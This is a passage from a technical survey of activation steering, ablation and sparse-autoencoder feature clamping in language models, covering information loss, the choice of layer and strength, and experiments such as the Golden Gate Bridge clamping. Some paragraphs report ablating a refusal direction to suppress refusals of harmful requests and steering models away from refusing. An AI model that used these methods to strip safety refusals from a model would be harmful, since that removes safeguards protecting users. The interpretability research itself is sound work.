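which is about 0.07 at α = 10 and 0.01 at α = 100. At the higher strength, normalisation gives the next step two inputs that are ten times more alike than before. The next step may then respond to both in nearly the same way, so usable information has fallen while recoverable information hasn't. The effect depends on α relative to the length of the activation. For activations of length 100, an α of 10 makes almost no difference, and Vu and Nguyen's measurements show lengths growing sharply with depth.

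Keeping the length fixed doesn't avoid the problem. Aparin and Gaintseva also test spherical steering, which turns each activation until its cosine with v reaches a target γ and restores the original length r. The part of the activation at right angles to v then has length

r√(1 − γ²)

If an activation of length 10 starts at right angles to v, the part perpendicular to v shrinks to 7.1 at γ = 0.7. After normalisation, the result is almost the same as adding αv with α = 10.

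In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests on seven language models, probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did about as well on activations scaled to length 1 as on the originals. Probes given only the length did little better than chance. Length did affect fluency, however. At γ = 0.7, making the rotated activation 20 per cent longer than the original gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison and hardly changed the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the extra length leaves more capacity for other information. But the next normalisation cancels the extra length, so the benefit has to come through the residual stream, where later layers add their output to a longer vector and change its direction less.

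Rounding can make an invertible edit irreversible. Many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so adding 100 to a coordinate of 0.3 gives 100.5 instead of 100.3. Adding 100 to a coordinate of 0.7 also gives 100.5. Subtracting 100 then returns 0.5 in both cases, so the two original values can no longer be told apart from that coordinate.

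This example is extreme because all of the added length falls on one coordinate. If a vector of length 100 is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each changes by 1.56. A value of 0.3 then becomes about 1.86, where representable numbers are 0.008 apart instead of 0.002. This is a fourfold loss of precision, far smaller than the loss in the first case. Rounding therefore does the most harm when the steering vector has a few very large coordinates.

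Thresholds inside the network can also hide differences. Samanta and colleagues trained the output stage of their autoencoders to suppress feature B in its output, while holding the internal representation fixed. Each output passes through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The AUROC for B fell from 0.853 to 0.504. When they restored only the bias, a constant the network adds just before the ReLU, the AUROC rose to 0.820. The training had pushed most of B's scores below zero, and the ReLU had turned them all into zero. Additive steering can do the same to any later unit with such a threshold, even though the steered activation still contains the difference.

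### Why ablated information comes back

An ablation removes a component from particular activations at a particular layer. If it covers only the last token, the next attention step can bring the concept back from earlier tokens. Even if it covers every token, a later layer can rebuild the component from what remains. In Jiang's example, ablation turned (y, y) into (0, y). A later layer that copies the second coordinate into the first would restore (y, y).

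Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found that a signal removed from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers, partly returned in later layers. They trained probes to tell passages the model had memorised, such as the MIT software licence, from paraphrases it hadn't, and tested them on held-out passages. To correct for differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of similar probes on two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. Ablating the probe's direction after the fourth layer cut this corrected score from 0.643 to 0.161 there, but the signal had partly recovered by the sixth layer. The model also still recited the passages, and their average log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116.

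One remedy is to ablate at every layer. The edits have to be fitted in order, because each one changes the activations that reach the next layer. *LEACE* (2023), which erases whatever a linear classifier can read, does this from the first layer to the last. Another option is to change the weights. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, replacing it with

W′ = W − vvᵀW

prevents it from writing anything along v. Doing this to all such matrices keeps the component at zero throughout the model.

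Even so, later training can restore the behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact. Glass and colleagues used this kind of weight edit to suppress refusals of harmful requests in five models, removing the direction fully in some and partly in others. The average refusal rate fell from 90 to 6 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised it to 61 per cent, although only about one training example in a thousand was a refusal. Fine-tuning had reversed less than 1 per cent of the weight edit, so the models evidently no longer needed that direction to refuse.

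Sometimes the output recovers without any training, even though the lost information does not come back. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated single attention layers of a language model and saw other layers compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads, though the compensation was partial and noisy. These results suggested that networks react when a component is ablated.

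Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensation does not require later units to adapt to the ablation. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a later unit always subtracts 30 per cent of what the neuron adds, so together they contribute 7. Ablating the neuron also leaves the later unit with nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10, and the later unit appears to have compensated for the loss.

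To test this, they had four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured the contribution of later units at each step. The contribution of a unit that switches on only after damage should jump, but most contributions changed roughly in a straight line. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the neurons' effect. The evidence covers one kind of question and a single answer token, so other forms of compensation may exist elsewhere.

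### Ablating to zero or to the mean

Directional ablation sets the component along v to zero, but zero need not be neutral. Suppose formal texts have a component of 6 and casual texts one of 4. Ablation moves both to 0, further from the formal texts than any casual text is. The alternative is to remove only the deviation from the data mean μ:

h′ = h − (v·h − c)v, where c = v·μ

Ablation to the mean clamps the feature at its average value, which is 5 if half the texts are formal. It erases the same number as ablation to zero and leaves the same recoverable information. But ablation to zero moves the formal texts by 6 and the casual ones by 4, whereas ablation to the mean moves each by 1. The average squared change is 26 for ablation to zero and 1 for ablation to the mean. *LEACE* proves that centring on the mean always gives the smallest average squared change for a given projection.

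The two can be compared on a scale suggested by Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, where 1 is the formal text, −1 is the casual text and 0 is the midpoint. Setting the component to 5 puts the text at 0 on this scale, as intended, but setting it to 0 puts the text at −5. An experimenter who zeroed the component to remove formality would therefore push the text five times as far to the casual side as an ordinary casual text. The output would not necessarily become five times as casual, because the linear response in Ahmad and colleagues' models levelled off beyond −1.

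The mean isn't neutral for every pair of texts either. If a pair has components of 5.4 and 5.2, its midpoint is 5.3, so setting both to the mean of 5 puts them at −3 on the same scale.

The same problem affects reflection. Reflecting around zero sends 6 to −6 and 4 to −4, which doesn't swap formal and casual. Reflecting around 5 does swap them, because it sends 6 to 4 and 4 to 6. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the plain formulas for ablation and reflection make the smallest possible change if the activations have a mean of zero, equal variance in every direction, and no correlations between coordinates.

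Real activations can fall far short of the first condition. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that last-layer activations in language models cluster around a shared direction far from zero, so ablating a vector that overlaps with that direction also alters ordinary text. In their version of the offset, c comes from texts without the concept instead of from all texts. In the formality example, this means clamping at 4, which makes formal texts casual and leaves a typical casual text unchanged.

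## Steering through a sparse autoencoder

The clamping formula in the table above uses one vector, v, both to measure a concept in an activation and to change the activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a separate vector for each step, and its features add up to only an approximation of the activation. Both differences affect how much information an edit destroys.

### How the autoencoder rewrites an activation

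An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For each feature i, the encoder computes a strength from the activation h:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Training sets the vector wᵢ and the number bᵢ, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's decoder direction dᵢ and adds everything up, together with a constant vector b₀:

ĥ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

The sum ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstruction error is the part of the activation that it misses:

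e = h − ĥ

Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises error and the second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with few features. A larger λ reduces the number of active features but increases the error. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features.

The reconstruction error can be large. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent in the error. The error also contains more than noise. In a study of published SAEs described by Shi and colleagues, a linear formula partly predicted the error from the activation, with an average R² per coordinate of between 0.15 and 0.72. In another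 study, removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the later layers evidently use some of what the features leave out.

### Three ways to steer with a feature

The simplest procedure treats the feature's decoder direction d as an ordinary steering vector and adds αd to the activation, without using the encoder. Ye and colleagues steered with SAE features this way to keep reconstruction error out of the edited activation.

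A second procedure encodes the activation, sets the chosen feature's strength to c, decodes, and passes the result on in place of the original:

h′ = ĥ + (c − f(h))d

This discards both the old strength f(h) and the error e. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the error is lost even if c equals f(h), so the procedure can change the model's output without changing any feature.

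The third procedure also clamps the feature but adds the error back. Since ĥ + e = h, the formula becomes

h′ = ĥ + (c − f(h))d + e = h + (c − f(h))d

Setting c to f(h) now returns the original activation exactly. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gets the same result for image patches by decoding both the original and the edited strengths and adding the difference between the two outputs to the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same form of edit but moves several features at once towards their strengths in another prompt.

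To illustrate the difference, suppose activations have three coordinates and an SAE without constants has two features, with decoder directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first feature's strength is 0.8 times the first coordinate, and the second feature's strength equals the second coordinate. Neither feature represents the third coordinate. For the activations (5, 1, −1) and (10, 1, 3), the first feature has strengths of 4 and 8, and the errors are (1, 0, −1) and (2, 0, 3).

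| Edit to the first feature | (5, 1, −1) becomes | (10, 1, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10d | (15, 1, −1) | (20, 1, 3) |
| Clamp to 10, return the reconstruction alone | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 1, 0) |
| Clamp to 10, add the error back | (11, 1, −1) | (12, 1, 3) |

Returning the reconstruction alone makes the two activations identical. It even erases the third coordinate, which is unrelated to the feature. Adding the error back keeps the activations distinct, but their difference in the first coordinate still shrinks from 5 to 1.

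How much of that difference survives depends on how strongly the encoder responds to the feature's own decoder direction. Let s = w·d, the amount by which w·h + b rises when h moves one unit along d. In the example, s is 0.8. If the feature was active before the edit, then afterwards

w·h′ + b = f(h) + s(c − f(h)) = (1 − s)f(h) + sc

Unless s is 1, one can solve for the old strength:

f(h) = (w·h′ + b − sc) / (1 − s)

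Subtracting (c − f(h))d from h′ then recovers h. For the first activation in the table, w·h′ is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so the old strength was (8.8 − 8)/0.2 = 4. The old first coordinate was therefore 11 − (10 − 4) = 5.

If s is exactly 1, w·h′ + b always equals c, so the old strength is lost. The clamping in the previous section is the special case in which v is used both to measure the strength and to change it. As s approaches 1, recovery becomes unstable because dividing by 1 − s magnifies any inaccuracy, fivefold at s = 0.8 and a hundredfold at s = 0.99. At s = 0.999, the first coordinates in the table would become 10.005 and 10.01, and bfloat16 rounds both to 10.

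The solution also assumes that the feature was active. With a ReLU encoder and s below 1, we can check this from h′, because w·h′ + b exceeds sc only if the feature was active. With s above 1, the edit can send two originals, one with the feature active and one with it inactive, to the same h′, so it is no longer invertible.

A good encoder should have s close to 1, since adding one unit of d to the activation ought to raise the feature's strength by one. In practice, then, clamping probably nearly destroys the old strength, even with the error kept. But the old strength is only one number per clamped feature, and the rest of the activation may contain the same information in another form, as with ablation.

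### The Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower

Templeton and colleagues made feature clamping widely known in 2024. They found a feature in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet that was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, although they had trained the SAEs only on text. When they clamped this feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

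A more telling test used a feature that was active on code for adding numbers, including a function that did no arithmetic itself but called another that added. Templeton and colleagues showed the model a function that multiplies its two inputs, asked for its output on 1 and 2, and clamped the feature to five times its maximum. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. It still read the inputs correctly and followed the code step by step, so the edit had replaced one operation without disturbing the rest of the task. When they clamped the code-error feature described earlier to minus five times its maximum and added a new input line to the prompt, the model rewrote the faulty code correctly, though the result was sensitive to the prompt's wording.

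These strengths are far outside the normal range. They include ten times the highest strength observed, as well as negative strengths, which a ReLU encoder never produces. Shi and colleagues add that Templeton and colleagues tuned the strengths by hand and presented selected successes. The results therefore show that some features control the output as their descriptions suggest, but not how many do.

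In May 2024, Anthropic put a model steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge online for a day. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward the Eiffel Tower in a later open replication proved harder. The chosen feature, at layer 15, had a maximum strength of 4.77 in its training data, while activation vectors at that layer had a norm of about 15. The experiment tested a range of steering strengths, using 50 prompts for each, and graded the answers on AxBench's three scales, each scored from 0 to 2.

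Weak steering had no effect. When the steering vector was about half as long as a typical activation, or roughly twice the feature's maximum activation, the model began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. Stronger steering produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a large metal structure, but it didn't mention the tower when giving ideas for starting a business. At 11, the tower appeared in the business ideas, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish.

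At the best steering strength, answers to 400 prompts averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The overall score was only 0.44, because it uses the harmonic mean of each answer's three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. Instructing the model to mention the tower, without steering, scored 1.67. Clamping the feature gave a higher concept score than adding it and didn't lower the other two scores, whereas AxBench had found clamping less effective in Gemma. Steering eight tower features across four layers was only slightly better than steering one. The experiment covers a single concept, but a much larger model has a similarly limited range of useful strengths. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), weak boosts to SAE features had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B and strong ones made its text incoherent.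 At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes corrected itself.

### How far the edits move an activation

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found that between 44.7 and 100 per cent of SAE-edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, according to Shi and colleagues' survey. Cassano's team used four SAEs to remove objects such as horses from images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL Turbo, and recorded the activation of every image patch at the edited layer with and without the edit.

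Most unedited activations had a length of about 100, while some edited ones reached 1,000. The strength of the edit varied by object, so Cassano and colleagues reported results for the median strength. Two of the methods multiplied the object's features by a negative number and returned only the reconstruction, and 51.3 and 44.7 per cent of their activations fell outside the unedited range of lengths. The other two kept the original activation and moved it along the decoder direction, and 99.5 and 100 per cent of their activations fell outside that range.

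Steering can push activations out of range even when it keeps the reconstruction error, since the methods that kept it produced the higher figures. The size of the edits is a more likely cause than dropping the error. Weaker edits often left the object in the picture, while the chosen strengths put visible artifacts in 43 to 61 per cent of the images. The comparison can't rank the two procedures, because the SAEs, the strengths and one of the image generators also differed.

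Activations this long may still contain recoverable information, but the later layers were not trained on them and may be unable to use it. The percentages come from strong edits meant to remove an object from an image, so they provide little evidence about mild steering or language models.

### Choosing features by what they change

Researchers usually label an SAE feature from the texts that activate it most, then steer with the feature whose label fits. This repeats the mistake of choosing a feature for steering because it detects the concept well. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured detection and steering separately in Gemma 2. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and took the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the feature's meaning.

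A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplified the feature. They then took the listed token that the model ranked highest and computed

(1 − r/|V|) × p

where r is the token's rank, |V| the size of the vocabulary and p the token's probability. The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unsteered run. Because the prompt is the same for every feature, each score needs only one new run of the model.

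One feature at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It was active on the word "primary", but steering strongly with it made the model continue "She saw a" with "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it gave a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few features scored highly on both measures. High input scores were common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third.

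Without selection, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number at random made no difference. The test is somewhat circular because it counts the same tokens used to compute the output score. AxBench is a more independent check because a language model grades whole answers. In Gemma-2-9B, requiring an output score of at least 0.1 raised the overall AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

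Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered run already scored well above those, perhaps because they had to sample new instructions. Selecting features improved on that run by a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. AxBench also provides only one SAE feature per concept at each layer, so discarding a feature discards its concept, and the filtered average covers fewer concepts than the scores of other methods. Still, features that change the output steer better than features chosen by activation alone, and AxBench's scores understated how well SAEs can steer partly because its features were chosen by activation.

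Clear feature descriptions don't help much in choosing what to steer with. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The rank correlation between interpretability and AxBench steering scores was 0.30, which means the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65 per cent of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, and close to zero or slightly negative among the densest.

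Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5 per cent compared with selecting features by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the selected features, interpretability no longer correlated with steering scores. Since these correlations compare whole SAEs, they can't show whether a particular well-described feature will steer badly.

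A feature with a correct label can fail to activate on some examples of its concept. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B for words beginning with S that was inactive on "short". A feature for that word also carried the information about its first letter, and ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. Clamping the S feature to zero while keeping the error would have no effect on "short", because c − f(h) is already zero.

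The available features also vary between training runs. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that training the same SAE from different random starting points can yield very different features, in which case the same edit to a concept changes the activations differently. But Shi and colleagues report one comparison in which 94 per cent of an SAE's 3,072 features had a counterpart in a second run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

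### Why an SAE misreads a steering vector

Feeding an ordinary steering vector to an SAE's encoder and listing the active features can reveal almost nothing about what the vector contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They built a difference-of-means vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B and encoded it with a published SAE. The two strongest features had strengths of 95.0 and 36.3. When they encoded a vector of zeros, the same two features were strongest, at 89.1 and 35.9.

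The cause is the constant b in the encoder. For a steering vector v = h⁺ − h⁻, the constant cancels:

(w·h⁺ + b) − (w·h⁻ + b) = w·v

The encoder nevertheless computes ReLU(w·v + b). Since steering vectors are much shorter than activations, b can easily dominate the result.

Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. Activations contain some components regardless of the prompt, and the SAE learns constants that offset them. The strongest feature in the list, for example, had a constant of 86.2, which cancelled a large negative component in ordinary activations. Subtracting one activation from another removes these shared components, and scaling the difference can't restore them.

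A separate error arises because an SAE can't give a feature a negative strength. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2 per cent were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour, so the vector should weaken them. The SAE instead gives them a strength of zero, and it may also activate an unrelated feature. One feature that the vector weakened had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with another that was rarely active on either set of prompts. Moving away from the first means moving towards the second, so the SAE activated the second.

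Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two activations separately and then subtracting:

h⁺ − h⁻ = Σᵢ (fᵢ(h⁺) − fᵢ(h⁻))dᵢ + (e⁺ − e⁻)

The encoder then receives only natural activations, and the differences in strength can be negative. But this adds a second reconstruction error, and any part of the two errors that they don't share remains unexplained.

A related method uses the SAE to build a better steering vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) encoded activations from examples with and without a concept. They amplified the features that best separated the two groups, added back the reconstruction error, and computed the vector from the results, using either a difference of means or a linear probe. During steering they only added this vector, so the edit was invertible. On six concepts in Llama-3.1-8B,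 including sycophancy and political speech, the success rate rose by 2 to 16 percentage points. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, because Zhao and colleagues tried 35 combinations of settings and tested each concept on only 50 prompts, so one answer changes the success rate by 2 points.

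## Choosing layer, tokens and strength in a language model

To use a steering vector, a researcher has to choose which layer to add it at, which tokens to add it to, and how strongly. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, only a narrow range of strengths was useful, and that range varied between prompts. The right layer and tokens are no easier to guess. Researchers therefore calibrate all three settings on validation prompts that they keep separate from the final test. The settings that work depend on what the later layers do with the added vector.

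### How the vector travels through a block

The added vector stays in the residual stream until the end, where it directly shifts the model's final word scores. It also enters the input of every later attention step and MLP (feed-forward layer).

An attention head multiplies each activation by three matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value u. It scores each token j up to the current token t by the dot product qₜ·kⱼ, and a softmax turns the scores into weights A(t, j) that sum to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ A(t, j)uⱼ.

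Suppose we add the same vector to every token, and ignore normalisation and the way models encode position. Every query then shifts by a fixed vector a, every key by b and every value by c. The head's output becomes

Σⱼ A(t, j)(uⱼ + c) = Σⱼ A(t, j)uⱼ + c

so it contains the full shift c whichever tokens the head attends to. The scores become

(qₜ + a)·(kⱼ + b) = qₜ·kⱼ + a·kⱼ + (qₜ + a)·b

The last term is the same for every j, and adding the same number to all scores doesn't change the softmax, so only a·kⱼ can change the attention weights.

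In practice, steering seems to redirect attention very little. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three language models towards or away from refusing requests, which worked on about 90 per cent of prompts. To block steering's effect on the attention scores, they ran the model without steering at each step, stored its attention weights and imposed them on the steered run. This lowered the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Doing the same with the values instead lowered it by 64 points.

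Freezing the values also blocks contributions to them from earlier steered layers. The loss was 47 points when Cheng and colleagues removed only the vector's own contribution to the values, and 45 points when they removed the vector from the inputs of the MLPs. The MLPs' direct share is therefore about as large as that of the values, though it ranged from 23 to 76 points across models and prompt sets. These losses overlap, so they can't be added to give a total. The experiment covers one behaviour, steered at one layer per model.

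Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found much the same with a very different kind of vector, trained by reinforcement learning to improve a model's maths. They studied the vector at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding it after the final attention step, where it could affect only the last MLP and the output, kept over half of the gain. Also adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest, while adding it to any single head's queries or keys did little. In Llama-3.1-8B, skipping attention kept about 70 per cent of the gain, but no single head accounted for the rest.

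The shift also changes as it passes through later layers, because each layer adds its own response. Sinii and colleagues compared the shift in each token's activation with the average shift. In Qwen, the cosine between the two was at least 0.8 one layer after the edit, fell to no lower than 0.3, and rose again towards the last layers. There the shift was nearly at right angles to the vectors they had trained for those layers, so steering an early layer doesn't simply reproduce the effect of steering a late one. Subtracting αv at a later layer would remove the vector itself but not what the layers in between had added.

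### Prompt tokens or generated tokens

Some researchers steer at a single token. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds the vector at the last token of the prompt, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Others steer at every token of the prompt, and Cheng and colleagues also steer at every token the model generates.

An edit to the prompt can still influence the end of a long answer, since later tokens keep attending to the prompt. But if only token s receives the vector, the value route shifts token t by A(t, s)c instead of c, so a token that puts 5 per cent of its attention on s gets 5 per cent of the shift. The same α therefore has a much weaker effect when applied at one token than at all of them, and the effect may fade as the answer grows and attention spreads over more text. Changing which tokens receive the vector means recalibrating α.

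No attention step follows the last layer, so an edit there affects only the prediction made at the edited token. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector for Qwen mainly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To". Appending "To" to the prompts of the unsteered model raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the favoured opening was "Step", and appending it worked better than steering when the model always chose its most probable token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbed later steps, where it was not needed. Editing every generated token may be a mistake when a behaviour depends on how an answer begins.

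### Which layer, and how many

The best layer varies with the model and the concept. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tried every layer of 14 models on 100 development prompts, using a vector for analogies. The best was layer 18 in Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen-2.5-32B, it was layer 45 in the base model and layer 25 in the version trained to follow instructions. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), sentiment steered best at a later layer than toxicity in a Qwen model (21 versus 10) but at an earlier layer in Llama (16 versus 20).

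The layer where a probe detects a concept best is not necessarily the best layer for steering it. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied two diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. In MDLM, the probe performed best at layer 8, but steering was strongest at layers 5 to 7. In SEDD, which has the same architecture but a different training objective, steering worked far better at layers 8 to 10 than at layers 5 to 7.

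A full search is slow. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 combinations, for each of five behaviours in three models. They then looked for a shortcut. For each layer, they projected the training activations onto the difference of means and computed

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺ + s⁻)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average projections of examples with and without the behaviour, and s⁺ and s⁻ are their variances. A high d′ means that the two groups hardly overlap. Computing it requires no extra runs, because the activations are already there from building the vector.

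The table shows how much of the best layer's improvement was kept by trying only the layer with the highest d′, or by picking the best of the top three on validation prompts. The figures are medians over models and behaviours.

| Task and activations used for the vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open answers, average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
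| Open answers, last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Open answers, last answer token | 33% | 90% |

Some steering attempts failed, which the medians don't show. With vectors from the last prompt token, steering Llama towards hallucination scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the best of the top three layers, compared with 0.97 at the best layer overall. Such failures are expected because d′ measures only separation and can't reveal a dead direction. Trying three layers somewhat reduces the risk of picking a dead direction, and requires testing 15 combinations instead of 110.

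Editing several layers at once can also strengthen the overall push, because the added vectors accumulate in the residual stream. *TopoSteer* compares edits at one, two and three layers, each with α = 1, so three layers push roughly three times as hard as one if their vectors are similar. A fair test of whether several layers work better would keep the total push the same. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) edits every layer where the vector classifies its own training examples with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are correct with the share of true examples that are flagged.) *Where to Steer* (2026) instead trains a predictor to choose a layer for each prompt.

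### When a single-layer edit fades

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate how happy, sad or angry a short story was after each sentence. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from activations, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. Adding one at a single early layer did not change the ratings. Probes at other layers showed that the shift disappeared within a few layers of the edit. When they edited layers 7 to 14 together, the shift lasted until the output. A difference-of-means vector, by contrast, changed the ratings when added at a single layer.

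Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues attribute the fading to later layers correcting the edit. They may be right, but editing several layers also applies more total steering, and directions near a probe's often steer weakly for their size. Each later probe also measures its own direction, so its output can fall even if the added vector is still in the residual stream. The information would then be recoverable but no longer usable by that probe. Repeating the single-layer edit at the same total strength as the multi-layer edit would help separate these explanations.

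If later layers correct edits, an earlier edit leaves more layers that could correct it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* suggests this is why Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself more clearly after edits at layer 33 than at layer 50. But later layers also turn the steering vector into behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40, near the middle of its model, so that half the network can still act on the edit.

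### Measuring strength

A value of α means little on its own. The added vector has length α‖v‖, and both ‖v‖ and the usual length of an activation vary between layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore reports the relative strength

η = |α|‖v‖ / r

where r is the typical length of an activation at the edited layer. With ‖v‖ = 5 and α = 2, the push is 10 per cent of an activation of length 100, but as long as the activation itself if that has length 10. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also uses a fraction of the activation length, so that it can compare models of different sizes.

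*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push separately for each token, with v shortened or lengthened to 1:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

It tests values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Since the push now depends on h, one might expect the edit to destroy information, as choosing α to reach a target cosine does. For α below 1 it doesn't. Let x be the component of h along v and p the length of the rest. The edit leaves the rest alone and changes x to

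x + α√(x² + p²)

which always rises with x, so each result comes from only one x. At α = 1, all activations that point exactly away from v end up at zero, and their original lengths are lost.

### From no effect to incoherence

As researchers increase the strength, the output typically hardly changes at first, then changes sharply, and finally becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive this pattern in a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after texts with the concept, minus the average after texts without it. Steering with the difference of means then changes the token's probability p(z) to

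p_α(z) ∝ p(z)e^(αM(z))

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose only three words can come next, and we steer towards joy:

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | 0 | 90% | 74% | 13% | 0% |
| "happy" | 1 | 9% | 20% | 27% | 6% |
| "ecstatic" | 2 | 1% | 6% | 60% | 94% |

At α = 1 the model still usually writes "fine". At α = 3 it mostly writes joyful words, and at α = 5 it almost always writes "ecstatic". The probability of "happy" rises and then falls as α increases, even though the word fits the concept.

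Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for small α, the model's average prediction error on its training text increases by about

½α² × (average variance of M)

Halving a small α therefore cuts the rise in prediction error to a quarter, but reduces the change in the concept only by about half. In tests of twelve concepts on eleven real models, prediction error rose on both sides of α = 0 as predicted, and the share of answers with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, punctuation marks sometimes became the most probable tokens before words related to the concept did.

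At very large α, a real transformer's output stops depending on the prompt if the vector is added to every token. The later layers normalise their inputs, so what they add stays bounded while αv keeps growing. After the final normalisation, almost only the direction of v remains. At α = 200, the most probable next words with the joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Information about the prompt can still be recovered at the edited layer, but the output no longer reflects the prompt's topic at all.

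### Two accounts of the curve

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in the model's belief that a concept applies. If p is the probability of an answer that matches the concept, they predict

log(p / (1 − p)) = aα + b + γN^κ

Here N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt, and a, b, γ and κ are constants fitted for each model and concept. Steering adds aα to the prior log-odds of the behaviour, and the examples add evidence. With a = 2, b = −4 and no examples, raising α from 0 to 4 in steps of 1 gives probabilities of 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 per cent. The log-odds rise by the same amount at each step, but the behaviour goes from unlikely to likely between α = 1 and α = 3.

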